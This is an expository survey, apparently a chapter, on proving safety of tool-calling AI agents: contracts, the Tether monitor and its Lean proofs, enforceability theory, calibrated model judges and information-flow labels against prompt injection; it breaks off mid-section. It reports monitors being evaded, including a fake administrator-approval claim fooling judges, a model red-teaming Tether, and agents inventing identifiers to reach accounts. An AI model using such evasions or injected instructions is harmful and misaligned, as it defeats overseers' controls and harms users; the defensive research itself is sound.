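*ToolGate* applies induction to agents that call tools. It keeps a trusted state $S$, a record of the facts the software has accepted so far. Each tool $t$ has a contract, with a precondition $P_t$ on $S$ and a postcondition $Q_t$ on $S$ and the tool's result $r$. If the result is well formed and satisfies $Q_t$, the software accepts it and replaces $S$ with $\mathrm{Update}_t(S,r)$. Otherwise it leaves $S$ unchanged.

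By the theorem, if the contracts are sound and the starting state satisfies an invariant $\mathrm{Inv}$, then every step of every reachable run is safe and every state satisfies $\mathrm{Inv}$.

The first conclusion is true by definition. A step is "safe" if, whenever the precondition held and the software accepted the result, the result satisfies the postcondition and the new state is $\mathrm{Update}_t(S,r)$. Accepting a result means checking that it satisfies the postcondition, and the software then performs exactly that update. Every step of every run is therefore safe, and proving this doesn't require induction.

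The conclusion about $\mathrm{Inv}$ has real content, but the rule for a single tool call includes this among its premises:

$$\mathrm{Inv}(S)\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{Inv}\big(\mathrm{Update}_t(S,r)\big)$$

That is the induction step. The rule for whole runs also assumes that $\mathrm{Inv}$ passes from each state to the next. The theorem is therefore correct, but it essentially restates the principle of induction for tool calls. It gives a bound only after somebody has chosen an invariant and proved that each tool's update preserves it. In the payments example, that meant finding $J$ and checking the cases for APPROVE and PAY. *ToolGate* works through the contract of one tool, which lists the files in a directory and moves nothing.

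These contracts would also be awkward to use for payments. In the formal definitions, a precondition depends only on $S$, and the published algorithm checks it before generating the tool's arguments. A precondition therefore can't test the amount $v$ unless the software first writes $v$ into $S$. The implementation may be able to check arguments, since the paper reports that precondition checks rejected 8.4% of calls for invented values.

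A bigger problem is that the postcondition check comes after the tool has run. In one of the paper's examples, a weather service leaves out the humidity, so the software discards the reply and tries another service. If a payment service paid an invoice but returned an incomplete confirmation, the same procedure could pay it again through another service. The trusted state would then record one payment when the company had made two. $\mathrm{Inv}$ could be true throughout, because it only covers what the trusted state records.

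The contracts seem to help agents finish their work. On three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses live tool servers, GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time on average with the contracts and 37.6% without them. This result is experimental and does not depend on the theorem.

### Tether's state and its eleven actions

In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) carry out the case analysis for a specific set of actions and a specific set of rules. They study agents that type commands into a terminal, and assume that an adversary knows all the rules and may choose every command, but cannot alter or bypass the monitor.

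Tether attaches a label to each piece of data. In the rule set the researchers tested, a label has two parts. Confidentiality runs from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and integrity is either Trusted or Untrusted. When data labelled $\ell_1$ mixes with data labelled $\ell_2$, the result's label, written $\ell_1\sqcup\ell_2$, takes the more restrictive value for each part.

The security state is $S=\langle T,p,\lambda\rangle$. $T$ is the label of everything now in the agent's working memory, which the paper calls the context taint. The agent's privilege level $p$ is User or Admin. The label of attribute $k$ of resource $r$ is $\lambda(r,k)$. A resource may be a file or a network address, and an attribute may be its content, location or size.

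Eleven abstract actions can change or use this state:

| Actions | What happens to the state |
|---|---|
| read, recvNet | $T$ takes in the label of the data that the agent sees |
| write, create, delete | The resource's labels take in $T$, or return to the lowest label on deletion |
| copy, concatenate, downloadNet | The destination takes on the label of the source, and $T$ stays the same |
| sendNet, uploadNet | Nothing changes, but the monitor can check labels before data leaves |
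| escalatePrivilege | $p$ changes |

A transition function $\delta$ gives the exact effect of each action. For reading, writing and copying, it is

$$\begin{aligned}
\delta(S,\ \mathrm{read}(r,k)) &= \langle T\sqcup\lambda(r,k),\ p,\ \lambda\rangle\\
\delta(S,\ \mathrm{write}(r,k)) &= \langle T,\ p,\ \lambda[(r,k)\mapsto\lambda(r,k)\sqcup T]\rangle\\
\delta(S,\ \mathrm{copy}(r,d)) &= \langle T,\ p,\ \lambda[(d,\mathrm{content})\mapsto\lambda(r,\mathrm{content})\sqcup\mathrm{loc}(d)]\rangle
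\end{aligned}$$

where $\lambda[x\mapsto\ell]$ means $\lambda$ with the label of $x$ changed to $\ell$, and $\mathrm{loc}(d)$ is the location label of the directory that contains $d$.

Suppose an agent copies a Sensitive inventory file over a Public status report. The report's label becomes Sensitive, so a command that could upload the report before the copy may now fail. Each further copy passes the label on, so one rule about uploads covers chains of copies of any length.

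### The proof over all sequences of actions

Before an action takes effect, the monitor applies the rule set to the current state. If we write $\hat\delta$ for the monitored step, then

$$\hat\delta(S,a)=\begin{cases}\delta(S,a) & \text{if the rule set allows } a \text{ in state } S\\ S & \text{if the rule set denies } a \text{ in state } S\end{cases}$$

A denied action leaves the security state unchanged. The experiments use 24 rules. If several rules match an action, one denial is enough to block it. If no rule matches, the monitor allows the action, so a gap in the rules would let actions through.

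Sistla and colleagues prove that the agent can't reach a bad state by showing that no finite list of actions, run through $\hat\delta$ one at a time, ends in a bad state. The theorem covers every list, so its proof doesn't depend on what produced the list. The proof is by induction on the length of the list, with a case for each of the eleven actions.

One result is that if $T$ starts at Sensitive or below, it never becomes Secret. Only read and recvNet change $T$, so the other nine cases are trivial. A rule allows read only if the data's confidentiality is at most Sensitive. Combining two labels that are at most Sensitive gives another such label, so $T$ stays within the limit. The recvNet case works the same way.

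The full invariant also requires that data labelled Secret at the start never reaches the agent's working memory. Sistla and colleagues define this movement of data without using the later labels, so the proof can't just assume those labels are correct. It needs a stronger condition, roughly that every location holding a copy of the secret data is labelled Secret.

The proofs are in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant in which a small core program checks every step. A language model wrote the proofs, but this does not weaken the result because Lean rejects any invalid proof. The same definitions run as the monitor, so nobody had to translate the verified rules into separate code.

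Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants of their rule set, for runs of any length:

1. If the agent starts without Secret data in its working memory, no Secret data ever enters it.
2. Once the agent has seen Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, the monitor denies every attempt to raise its privileges.
3. The monitor denies every change to a protected system path, apart from listed exemptions.
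4. Once the agent has seen Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, the monitor denies every change to a protected path other than a cache, even a path that the task would otherwise let it edit.
5. Secret data never leaves the local network, and Sensitive data goes only to local hosts or the application's own services.
6. No data reaches a host on the blocklist.
7. If the task has a list of allowed hosts, the agent exchanges data only with those hosts, the local network and the application's services.

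The invariants differ in how much they add to the rules, a question that also applies to ToolGate. The blocklist invariant nearly restates the rules that deny sending and uploading to blocked hosts. The second and fourth invariants depend on the agent's history and also require that $T$ never falls, which is true because reading only adds to it. The first and fifth require following data through any number of copies, and are much harder to see by reading the 24 rules and their exemptions.

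All seven theorems depend on the starting labels. In the experiments, a file that matched no labelling rule counted as Public and Trusted. If somebody forgets to label the payroll file, the monitor may allow the agent to upload it without contradicting any of the theorems.

### Replaying recorded agents

A terminal command is not one of the eleven actions, but it may involve hundreds of such actions. Tether therefore has a second component, Isolate, which runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. Isolate records the command's calls to the operating system and translates them into abstract actions. The changes become permanent if the monitor allows every action; otherwise, Isolate discards them.

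Isolate over-approximates data flow. When a program reads one file and then writes another, Isolate treats the second as containing data from the first, even if the program wrote something unrelated. This catches flows that Isolate can't observe directly, but causes some false alarms.

Sistla and colleagues tested the system by replaying recorded runs from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest has system-administration tasks in 88 Linux containers, and LinuxArena has software-engineering tasks in ten simulated production environments. The agent had only its main task in the benign runs, and was given a harmful side task as well in the adversarial runs.

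The researchers excluded runs that they could not replay from start to finish or whose outside services they could not imitate. From the rest, they selected runs in which Isolate could capture every action and Tether had a definition for it. This left 344 adversarial and 1,590 benign runs. Tether blocked all the adversarial runs and wrongly blocked 74 (4.7%) of the benign ones.

For comparison, they tested Auto Mode, a feature of the coding agent Claude Code in which a language model reviews each command. They ran the reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5, first with Auto Mode's own rules and then with Tether's rule set and task-specific lists added to its instructions.

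| Monitor | Adversarial runs blocked | Benign runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, own rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, Tether's rules added | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

With the added rules, Auto Mode raised fewer false alarms than Tether but missed 37 attacks, almost all of them on MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, it blocked 143 of 145 adversarial runs and only 1.7% of benign ones, compared with 5.0% for Tether, so some users might prefer it there. Auto Mode's verdict on the same run could change from one attempt to the next.

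The comparison favours Tether in two ways. It includes only runs whose actions Tether can model, while a language model can at least attempt the others. The researchers also kept revising the rule set and testing it on benchmark runs until it stopped blocking too many benign ones. They set each task's labels and permissions from its main task, without using the side tasks. Even so, 4.7% is probably too low an estimate for work the rules were not tuned on.

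However, some of the 74 false alarms are debatable. In 50, the agent edited a protected path without being asked to, and in seven it contacted a host not declared in the task. A company might well want to stop both. The remaining 17 came from commands such as a search through every file, which opens secret files even if the agent never uses their contents.

Replay also cannot show what a blocked agent would have done next. It might have found a permitted way to finish the task, given up, or tried something worse. To examine the last possibility, Sistla and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash try to defeat the monitor on ten tasks, with up to 15 rounds for each. The model succeeded 40% of the time against an early version and never against the third. The failures the researchers describe were in Isolate's tracing, which the Lean proofs do not cover, so a theorem about abstract actions can be true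 even when the translation into those actions is wrong.

### What Tether leaves out of scope

Many of the excluded runs used background processes or databases, whose effects Tether does not model in detail. Sistla and colleagues wrote a stricter rule set that blocks these operations altogether, though it could ask the user first instead. They estimate that it would intercept a further 36.3% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 71.5% of LinuxArena runs. But the stricter rules apply to every operation of these types, harmful or not, and an agent that can never access a database would be useless for much ordinary software work. The researchers give no false-alarm rate for these rules.

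In 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs, no monitor of this kind can judge what the agent is doing, because that requires reading the content. For example, an agent that is allowed to edit a program may make a harmful change to it. The file, the label and the action are all permitted, so the change breaks no rule about the flow of data. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding a language model to classify such content, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifier being right.

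The prototype can read encrypted web traffic only when the traffic goes to the imitation services in the test environment, and its tracing tool slows commands down considerably. Tether also does not prove noninterference, which is a property of how results compare across runs rather than of any single run.

### What a proof for every policy cannot show

A theorem that holds for every policy also holds for a policy that proposes nothing, so it cannot establish that the agent ever pays an invoice. For the written policy, one could prove that it approves any matching invoice that fits under the cap. That proof relied on the policy's code, whereas the universal proof covers every policy because it doesn't depend on any policy's code.

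The rules can also be useless even when every proof succeeds. If a programmer mistyped the limit in APPROVE as 0 instead of 100, the agent could approve only amounts of zero, and the proof of the $100,000 cap would still succeed. *Verifying cryptographic protocols, II* (Paulson, 2022) describes the same danger for a protocol that cannot run, perhaps because its message formats don't match. Every safety property then holds trivially, because nothing happens. As a precaution, Paulson first proves that at least one trace reaches the protocol's final message. For the payments agent, a trace that approves 60 and then pays it would be enough. This shows that the rules permit useful work, but not that the language model will do any.

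The cap does not restrict who gets the money either, but the company could add a condition to APPROVE's guard that requires the supplier to be on an approved list. The guard could also require $v$ to equal the amount of a registered, unpaid invoice, which would stop the model from approving a miscopied figure.

Each of these conditions lets the company prove more but takes a decision away from the model. The company bought the model to handle cases that nobody had written rules for, such as an invoice that matches no purchase order but is obviously genuine. If the guard fixes the recipient, amount and date of every payment, it will refuse that invoice, and the company will in effect be back to a written policy.

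## What a check before each action can and cannot enforce

The guard on APPROVE is a simple monitor that allows or blocks each action before it takes effect. A company might want its monitor to enforce rules beyond a cap, such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" or "no email to an outsider contains personal data". No monitor can enforce the confirmation rule just by allowing and blocking payments, and the email rule requires a judgement that software sometimes gets wrong.

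### Halting, holding back and releasing

Schneider (2000) showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor that can only watch a single run and halt it can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has to decide from what has happened so far, and halting a run also rules out everything it might have done next, so halting is justified only when the next action would make a violation certain. If a property is not a safety property, some run violates it without ever reaching such a point. The rule about confirmations is not a safety property, because a missing confirmation may still arrive later.

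*Enforceable Security Policies* also excludes rules about the flow of information, because observing a single run is not enough to tell whether the agent obeyed them. For example, whether an email reveals a salary depends on what the agent would have written in another run where the salary was different.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) analyses monitors, called edit automata, that can suppress or insert actions as well as halt a run. To enforce the rule about confirmations, an edit automaton holds back each payment until the confirmation arrives. If none arrives, the payment never happens, so the rule is not broken. This works when the confirmation comes from a manager, but if it is the bank's receipt, the agent waits forever because the bank never receives the payment.

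Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's setting by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A deadline such as "The agent deals with every invoice by its due date" is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot stop the date from arriving or make the agent act.

### Shielding a learned policy

A monitor that cannot block an event can sometimes keep it from breaking a limit by acting earlier. Suppose the bank will charge a $5,000 fee against the agent's $100,000 spending cap, on a day that nobody knows in advance. A total of $98,000 is within the cap, but the fee would raise it to $103,000. The monitor therefore has to stop the agent at $95,000 until the bank has charged the fee.

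In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues introduced a general way to compute such limits for policies trained by reinforcement learning, which they called shielding. It needs a safety property and a finite model of how the environment can respond to each action. The method treats the run as a game in which the policy chooses actions and the environment chooses responses:

1. Start with the set of all states that satisfy the property.
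2. Remove every state from which, whatever the policy does, the environment can leave the set.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

In the example, this removes the states in which the fee is still due and the total is above 95. The shield then allows an action only if every possible response to it leads to a remaining state. The remaining states form an inductive invariant of the shielded system, so the algorithm finds the stronger property that a person had to invent for the payments agent.

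The removals must end because the model is finite. With totals in whole thousands and one fee, at most 202 states are within the cap. A real payments agent handles supplier names, email addresses and free text, with no fixed limit on any of them. Someone has to reduce these inputs to a finite model, and the shield's guarantee covers only what that model includes.

### Soundness and transparency

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) develops a theory for agents whose tool calls carry unbounded data and cannot be undone. Before each action, a monitor makes a decision based on the proposed action and the actions that have already taken effect. It can also use the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about them. The first part of the theory assumes that these answers are always correct.

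Ray requires a monitor to be both sound and transparent to enforce a property. It is sound if the executed actions satisfy the property whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if, whenever all the agent's proposals comply, each takes effect unchanged at the step where the agent proposes it. Requiring both rules out a monitor that is sound only because it blocks everything or transparent only because it allows everything.

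Let $\varphi$ be a property that at least one run satisfies. A finite run is a good prefix if it can be extended to a run that satisfies $\varphi$. According to Theorem 1, a monitor can enforce $\varphi$ exactly when $\varphi$ is a safety property and the monitor has enough memory to recognise the good prefixes. In Ray's model, that memory consists of a finite control state, a few stored values and some counters, including one for each key (a recipient, for example).

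If $\varphi$ is a safety property, the monitor tracks the run and blocks any action after which $\varphi$ could no longer be satisfied. The executed run then never violates $\varphi$, and the monitor does not need to block compliant actions.

For the converse, suppose $\varphi$ is not a safety property. Then some endless run $x_1,x_2,x_3,\ldots$ violates $\varphi$ even though all its finite prefixes are good. Let the agent propose these actions in order, and suppose the monitor has allowed the first $t-1$. Some compliant run also begins with $x_1,\ldots,x_t$, and a transparent monitor must allow $x_t$ in that run. The two runs are identical up to this point, so it must allow $x_t$ here too. By induction, the monitor allows the whole violating run, so it is not sound.

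This argument needs soundness to apply to the entire infinite run. Ray's formal definition is weaker, because it forbids only finite runs that make a violation certain. Under that definition, a monitor that allows everything would enforce the rule about confirmations, and the theorem would be false. In the written proof, Ray overlooks this and claims that the violating run has a bad prefix, despite having chosen a run that has none. Requiring the entire run to satisfy $\varphi$ repairs the proof.

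Ray uses the confirmation rule as an example of what edit automata can enforce and these monitors cannot. A payment followed by a confirmation complies with the rule, so transparency requires the monitor to allow the payment. The agent may then never obtain the confirmation, and nobody can reverse the payment.

A company can often avoid the problem by changing the rule. "No payment leaves until a manager has confirmed it" is a safety property, which a monitor can enforce by blocking unconfirmed payments. But the monitor will also block payments that a manager would have confirmed afterwards.

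### Checking a rule set in advance

A programmer can mistype a condition and produce a rule set that never blocks anything. For some kinds of rules, no algorithm can decide whether a rule set can ever block an action.

Ray proves that no algorithm can determine in advance, for every rule set, whether the monitor can ever block something, if the monitor has two counters that the rules can increase, decrease and test for zero. A machine with two such counters and a finite list of instructions can simulate any computer program. Ray makes the instruction to halt count as a violation, so the rule set can block something exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Running such a monitor is still easy, since it performs one step per proposal.

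Caps and revocations are easier to check. Suppose the rules limit how much each recipient can receive per day and forbid all payments after the user revokes permission. The counters only go up, and each rule compares one counter with a fixed number. Ray shows that the check for such rule sets is in PSPACE, so an algorithm can do it with memory polynomial in the length of the rule set, although it may take exponential time.

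Two simplifications make this possible. First, a total cannot go down, so if the cap is 100, the algorithm needs only the values from 0 to 101, with 101 representing every total over the cap. Second, recipients do not affect each other's totals, so if the rules can block a payment to anyone, a run with a single recipient is enough to show it. A new day starts a new counter, provided the date comes from a clock that the agent cannot alter.

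The payments agent's cap also fits these restrictions, because $s+\mathrm{sum}(P)$ rises at APPROVE and stays the same at PAY. Refunds that restore the budget do not fit, because they lower the counter. Rules that compare two counters do not fit either, because the difference between two rising counters can fall.

Designers of real permission engines restrict their languages too. Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for writing permissions, has no loops, which makes its rule sets easier to analyse automatically. It is the clearest example of a formally specified engine in use for agents. Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents, uses Cedar to decide whether a tool call may reach the tool. Cedar's designers defined its semantics in Lean and proved that it denies a request unless some rule permits it, and that a rule forbidding a request always overrides any rule that permits it. Tether,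 by contrast, allows a request when no rule matches.

A Cedar decision depends only on the request, the rules and the data supplied with them. The engine keeps no running total, so enforcing a spending cap requires other software to supply the current total with each request and update it with each payment. The proofs about Cedar do not cover that software.

### When a judge can be wrong

Ordinary code can check whether an email's recipient is on an approved list, but it generally cannot tell whether the text contains personal data. Usually another model has to judge that. In the second part of Ray's theory, a judge gives each proposal a score between 0 and 1, and the monitor blocks any proposal whose score reaches a threshold $\theta$.

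Such a monitor can miss a violation or block a compliant email. Lowering $\theta$ reduces misses but increases false blocks. The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics gives the lowest possible rate of false blocks for each rate of misses, given fixed information about the emails. More judges or rules cannot beat that limit unless they add new information.

To choose a threshold with a guarantee, Ray uses conformal calibration. The company collects $n$ known violations, has the judge score them, and sets

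$$\hat\theta=\text{the } k\text{-th smallest score},\qquad k=\lfloor (n+1)\,\delta\rfloor,$$

where $\delta$ is the highest acceptable probability of missing a violation. If $k=0$, the monitor blocks everything. A new violation gets through only if its score is below $\hat\theta$, which puts it among the $k$ lowest of the $n+1$ scores. If it is equally likely to have any rank among them, the probability of this is at most $k/(n+1)$, which is at most $\delta$.

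The calculation works for any distribution of scores, but it assumes that the old and new violations are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a company may by chance get a threshold that misses more than a fraction $\delta$ of violations.

A 5% target requires at least 19 known violations, because with fewer, $k$ is 0. If a run has 20 steps and the company wants at most a 5% chance of any miss in the whole run, the simplest method is to divide the 5% equally among the steps. This allows 0.25% per step and requires at least 399 known violations. Ray also gives a version that calibrates on complete runs, so it doesn't need to divide the target.

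Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that call tools. Only 35 of the instructions were violations, and each calibration used about half of those, so every monitor blocked everything at the 5% target for missed violations. At the 10% target, a monitor using Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of compliant instructions. Ray gave the judges only the instructions, without the surrounding conversation, so a judge with more context might do better.

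An attacker can break exchangeability by writing violations that look harmless. Ray added a 16-token claim of administrator approval to the text the judges read. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, this clearly increased the miss rate for eight of the 11 judges, by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B went from missing 23% of the violations to 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to miss fewer, but those changes could be due to chance.

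If an attacker can raise the miss probability by at most $\eta$ at each of $H$ steps, the bound for a run becomes $\delta+H\eta$. To use this formula, the company needs a proven upper limit on $\eta$, but an experiment with one added sentence gives only a lower limit.

### Blocking changes what the agent does next

Even without an attacker, a monitor can change the distribution of an agent's proposals by blocking some of them. Ray gives an example with two systems, which we can picture as payments agents. If the first payment goes through, both agents make a harmless second proposal. If a monitor blocks it, one agent stops, while the other proposes a new payment that may also break the rules. Their records are identical without a monitor, so the company can find out which agent it has only by running it with the monitor on.

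Ray did this with a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, on 949 AgentDojo runs per condition. Each run included an attempt to hijack the agent through text it read. With a 3B judge, successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the monitor blocked 78% of all tool calls and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. With a 7B judge and a higher threshold, the monitor blocked 12% of calls, 30 attacks succeeded, and task success was 24.3%. In the workplace tasks, no attack succeeded even without a monitor, but the 3B judge reduced task success from 26.4% to 16.3%.

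In a repeat on 389 pairs of runs, five attacks succeeded only when the 3B judge was on. Ray takes these as proof that blocking diverted the agent into new attacks. That may be true of some, but random variation between runs could account for a few, since the totals also changed between the original and the repeat. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 38 without a monitor and rose from four to nine with the 3B judge.

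### When blocking helps the agent succeed

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of using a verifier on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks. In the version with the strictest checks, the same model acted as planner, actor and verifier, and the verifier's instructions included the company's rules. The agent could revise an action after a rejection. The verifier was not a strict monitor, because if it rejected three attempts in a row, the third went through anyway.

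A run succeeded if it left the database in the correct state. It succeeded safely if it also followed the procedures, such as verifying the customer's identity. The figures are averages over three repetitions:

| Agent and tasks | Success without verifier | Success with verifier | Safe success without verifier | Safe success with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
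| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The full system used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent, but success hardly changed. Despite the paper's subtitle, this is weak evidence for a trade-off between safety and success. Safe success was already close to zero without the verifier, so blocking did not cause the low figures.

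Sah and colleagues report that the verifier caught 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's forbidden proposals in retail, but their audit found invented or ungrounded identifiers in 93.7% of that model's retail runs across all versions of the agent. In one case, a customer declined to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and gained access to an account. The two percentages are hard to reconcile unless the verifier usually failed to detect such identifiers.

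The researchers attribute the low safe success rate to agents' inability to recover after a block. But among runs with a verifier, those with a rejection and no tool error succeeded only slightly less often than those with neither (18.7% versus 21.3%). Dantas and colleagues call the verifier tax the most consequential finding in their review, though they note that it rests on this one study and needs replication.

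*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that blocking made an agent more successful on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The tools in these tasks carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's rules forbid. In 78% of the tasks that GPT-4o mini failed, it left the database in the wrong state without any error message.

Their monitor was four short pieces of code that compared a proposed change with the database before the change took effect. Across 50 tasks with five attempts each, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The gain was almost the same when they repeated the experiment with 15 new attempts per task. The agent also became more consistent, and its probability of succeeding in all five attempts at a task rose from 8% to 26%.

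Most of this came from a check on whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. In the audit, this check blocked 161 calls, all correctly. By contrast, a check on baggage allowances blocked 42 calls, 40 of which were legitimate. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same monitor, but the researchers did not repeat that experiment. On eight retail tasks, where the tools already refuse most forbidden requests, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, which could be due to chance.

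Reddy and colleagues tested the checks on the same tasks they had used to select them, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks. Their software also lets a call through if the check crashes. This avoids some false blocks, but the monitor is not sound unless somebody proves that the checks never crash.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adds advice to the blocking. It uses a language model to translate a written manual into formal rules, then solves a game between the agent and its environment, as in shielding. The solution identifies which tool calls would make compliance impossible and which would make progress. If a travel-booking agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the booking, quotes the relevant rule and suggests the distance check.

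MENTOR also blocks the call that ends the task while any duty, such as making the booking, remains. This is consistent with Theorem 1, because "the agent does not finish before it has booked" is a safety property. MENTOR cannot make the agent book, and it lets the agent stop after a preset number of calls.

Anand and colleagues counted a task as reliable only if the agent completed it correctly in all five runs. On four sets of tasks from MANTRA, the group's own benchmark, MENTOR raised GPT-5.4 mini's scores from 62% to 77%, 49% to 63%, 21% to 40% and 34% to 61%. Claude Haiku 4.5's scores rose by 3 to 14 points. The guarantee is limited because nobody proved that the translated formal rules match the manual, and a language model still interprets the task and some of the tools' replies.

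*The Verifier Tax* and *Reason Less, Verify More* both include airline tasks from the same family of benchmarks, so the subject matter does not explain their different results. The kind of violation probably explains much of the difference. A forbidden cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state, which makes the run a failure, so blocking the cancellation gives the agent another chance to succeed. An agent that skips an identity check can still leave the database correct, and in that case blocking the violation cannot turn a failure into a success. The check's accuracy also matters. Reddy and colleagues' cancellation check read the booking itself and made no mistakes in the audit, whereas Ray's 3B judge blocked most of what the agent tried to do.

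Telling the agent why an action was blocked may matter as much as blocking it. Reddy and colleagues gave a reason for each rejection but did not test a version without reasons. The closest comparison is in MENTOR's experiments. Gemma 4 reliably completed 16% of the retail tasks without a monitor, 19% with AgentSpec, and 40% with MENTOR's written advice. AgentSpec blocked calls using rules from MENTOR's own translation process. The two systems also interpret tools' replies differently, so advice may not account for the whole gap. Advice also does not extend what a monitor can enforce, because the agent can ignore it, and Llama 3.1 sometimes failed to benefit from it.

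## Proving that untrusted text cannot influence an action

Prompt injection is an attack in which an agent's language model follows instructions in text that it should treat only as data. For example, a supplier might hide "pay this into our new account" in an invoice, and the agent might make the payment although its user never asked for it.

A company would like to prove that an email did not influence a payment. A single run cannot prove this, which is why Schneider excluded rules about information flow. If the agent read an email and then paid Acme $1,200, its log would look the same whether its user or the email had asked for the payment. The email has no influence if the payment is the same for every possible email, with everything else unchanged.

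Nobody can run the agent on every possible email, but software can label each piece of data with its origin during a single run, and a theorem can show that the labels record every influence. Tether tracks labels but does not prove such a theorem. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves one for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents.

### Labels and noninterference

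The simplest scheme has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. The notation $\ell_1\sqsubseteq\ell_2$ means that data labelled $\ell_1$ may flow to a place that accepts $\ell_2$. Trusted data may go where untrusted data is accepted, but not the reverse, so $T\sqsubseteq U$ and $U\not\sqsubseteq T$. Labels combine with $\sqcup$ as in Tether, so anything computed partly from an untrusted email is also untrusted. Secrecy can be handled the same way with the labels Public and Secret, where Public $\sqsubseteq$ Secret.

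To compare runs, we define an observer at level $m$ who sees exactly the data whose labels may flow to $m$. Two programs or values are indistinguishable at $m$, written $e_0\sim_m e_1$, if they differ only in parts this observer cannot see. For example, an observer at T can't distinguish two programs that differ only in the text of an email labelled U.

Now start two runs from conversations $C_0$ and $C_1$ and programs $e_0$ and $e_1$. If they finish, let $C_0'$ and $C_1'$ be the final conversations and $V_0$ and $V_1$ the results. Termination-insensitive noninterference at $m$ is the property that

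$$C_0\sim_m C_1\ \wedge\ e_0\sim_m e_1\ \wedge\ \text{both runs finish}\ \Longrightarrow\ C_0'\sim_m C_1'\ \wedge\ V_0\sim_m V_1.$$

If the recipient and amount of a payment are labelled T in the result, the observer at T sees them, so they must be the same whatever the email contained. A payment tool can therefore check that its inputs are labelled T and stop the run if they are not. The email can still affect whether the run finishes, which a termination-insensitive guarantee allows.

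The labels over-approximate influence. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to send a reminder about a meeting, using details from Bob's email. When the email was harmless, the agent sent the reminder. When the email ended with a request to cancel, the agent sent Bob a cancellation. Both outgoing messages were labelled U because they depended on Bob's email. A check that requires T would have blocked the useful reminder along with the attack.

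### Conversations as part of the program

LLMbda adds three operations on a conversation with a language model to an ordinary language of functions:

- `@e` sends the value of `e` as a prompt, then parses the response as data or code and runs it.
- `fork e` runs `e` on a temporary copy of the conversation, then restores the original.
- `clear` empties the conversation.

The conversation has its own label, which covers everything sent so far. If an agent pastes an email into its main conversation, that label becomes U, and so does the label of everything the model writes afterwards. The agent can avoid this by forking the conversation, clearing the copy and asking for a summary of the email there. The summary is still labelled U, but the main conversation stays T and can still produce tool calls that the payment tool accepts.

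The dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, relies on the same separation. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads the data but cannot call tools. A programmer can write this arrangement or a different one in LLMbda, and the theorem covers both.

### What happens at a prompt

The rules also use a program-counter label, $pc$, which records what data determined that the current step would run at all. If the program branches on an untrusted value, $pc$ is U inside the branch. With conversation text $c$ labelled $\ell_c$, the expression `@e` runs as follows:

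1. The interpreter evaluates `e`, combines every label inside the resulting value into one label $n$, and erases the labels to leave plain text.
2. It stops the run unless $pc\sqsubseteq\ell_c$.
3. It adds the text to the conversation, whose label becomes $\ell_c\sqcup n$.
4. It gets a response $r$ from the model.
5. It adds $r$ to the conversation, parses it and runs the resulting expression with $pc$ set to the conversation's label.

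Leaving out some bookkeeping, the rule for the last two steps is

$$\frac{pc\sqsubseteq \ell_c\qquad M(c)(r)>0\qquad \ell_c\vdash \ell_c{:}(c\cdot r),\ \mathrm{parse}(r)\ \Downarrow\ C',V}{pc\vdash \ell_c{:}c,\ \mathbf{recv}\ \Downarrow\ C',V}$$

where $\ell_c$ now includes the prompt's label, $c\cdot r$ is the conversation with the response added, and $M(c)(r)$ is the probability that the model answers $c$ with $r$. The rule requires only that this probability is positive. It includes nothing about the model's weights or training. The parser can be any function too, so the theorem holds even if an attacker can make it produce any code.

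The check in step 2 prevents a less obvious leak. Suppose a program sends "Remember this value: x = false", then sends "Set x = true" only if a secret is true, and finally asks for `x`. Without the check, if the secret is false, the program would skip the second message, so the conversation would stay public and the public answer would reveal the secret. LLMbda stops the run if the secret is true, because a step that depends on a secret may not write to a public conversation.

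### Where the learned model enters the proof

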